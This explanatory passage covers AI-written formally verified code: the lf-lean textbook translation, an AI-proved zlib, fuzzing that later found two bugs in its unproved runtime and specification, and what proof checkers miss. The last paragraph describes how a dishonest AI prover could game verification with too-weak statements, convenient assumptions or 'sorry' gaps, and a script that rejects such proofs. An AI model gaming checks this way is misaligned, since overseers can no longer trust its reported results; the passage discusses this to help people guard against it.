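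Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. The work took people about two days, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. The developers defined what counts as a correct translation once, for all the statements, so the human work didn't grow with the number of statements.

AI agents also wrote a verified version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. According to clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026), they proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, at every compression level. The proof covers every input, whereas many property-based tests check this kind of property only on a sample.

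In April 2026, somebody tested that program anyway, running it 105 million times with random inputs, and found two bugs. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses the search. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes one of the bugs, a buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that every Lean program needs in order to run. The other bug let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The code covered by the proofs had no memory errors, and only testing could have found either bug.

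A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is what anyone wanted. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against assuming that formal code is good code, especially when an AI system writes it. A careless or dishonest prover can choose a statement that is too weak, add a convenient assumption, or leave a gap. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Sankar and colleagues run a script that rejects any theorem that relies on "sorry" or on a non-standard assumption. No script can check whether their 583 lines of policy are what the airline would want, so people still have to read those lines and test them on examples.
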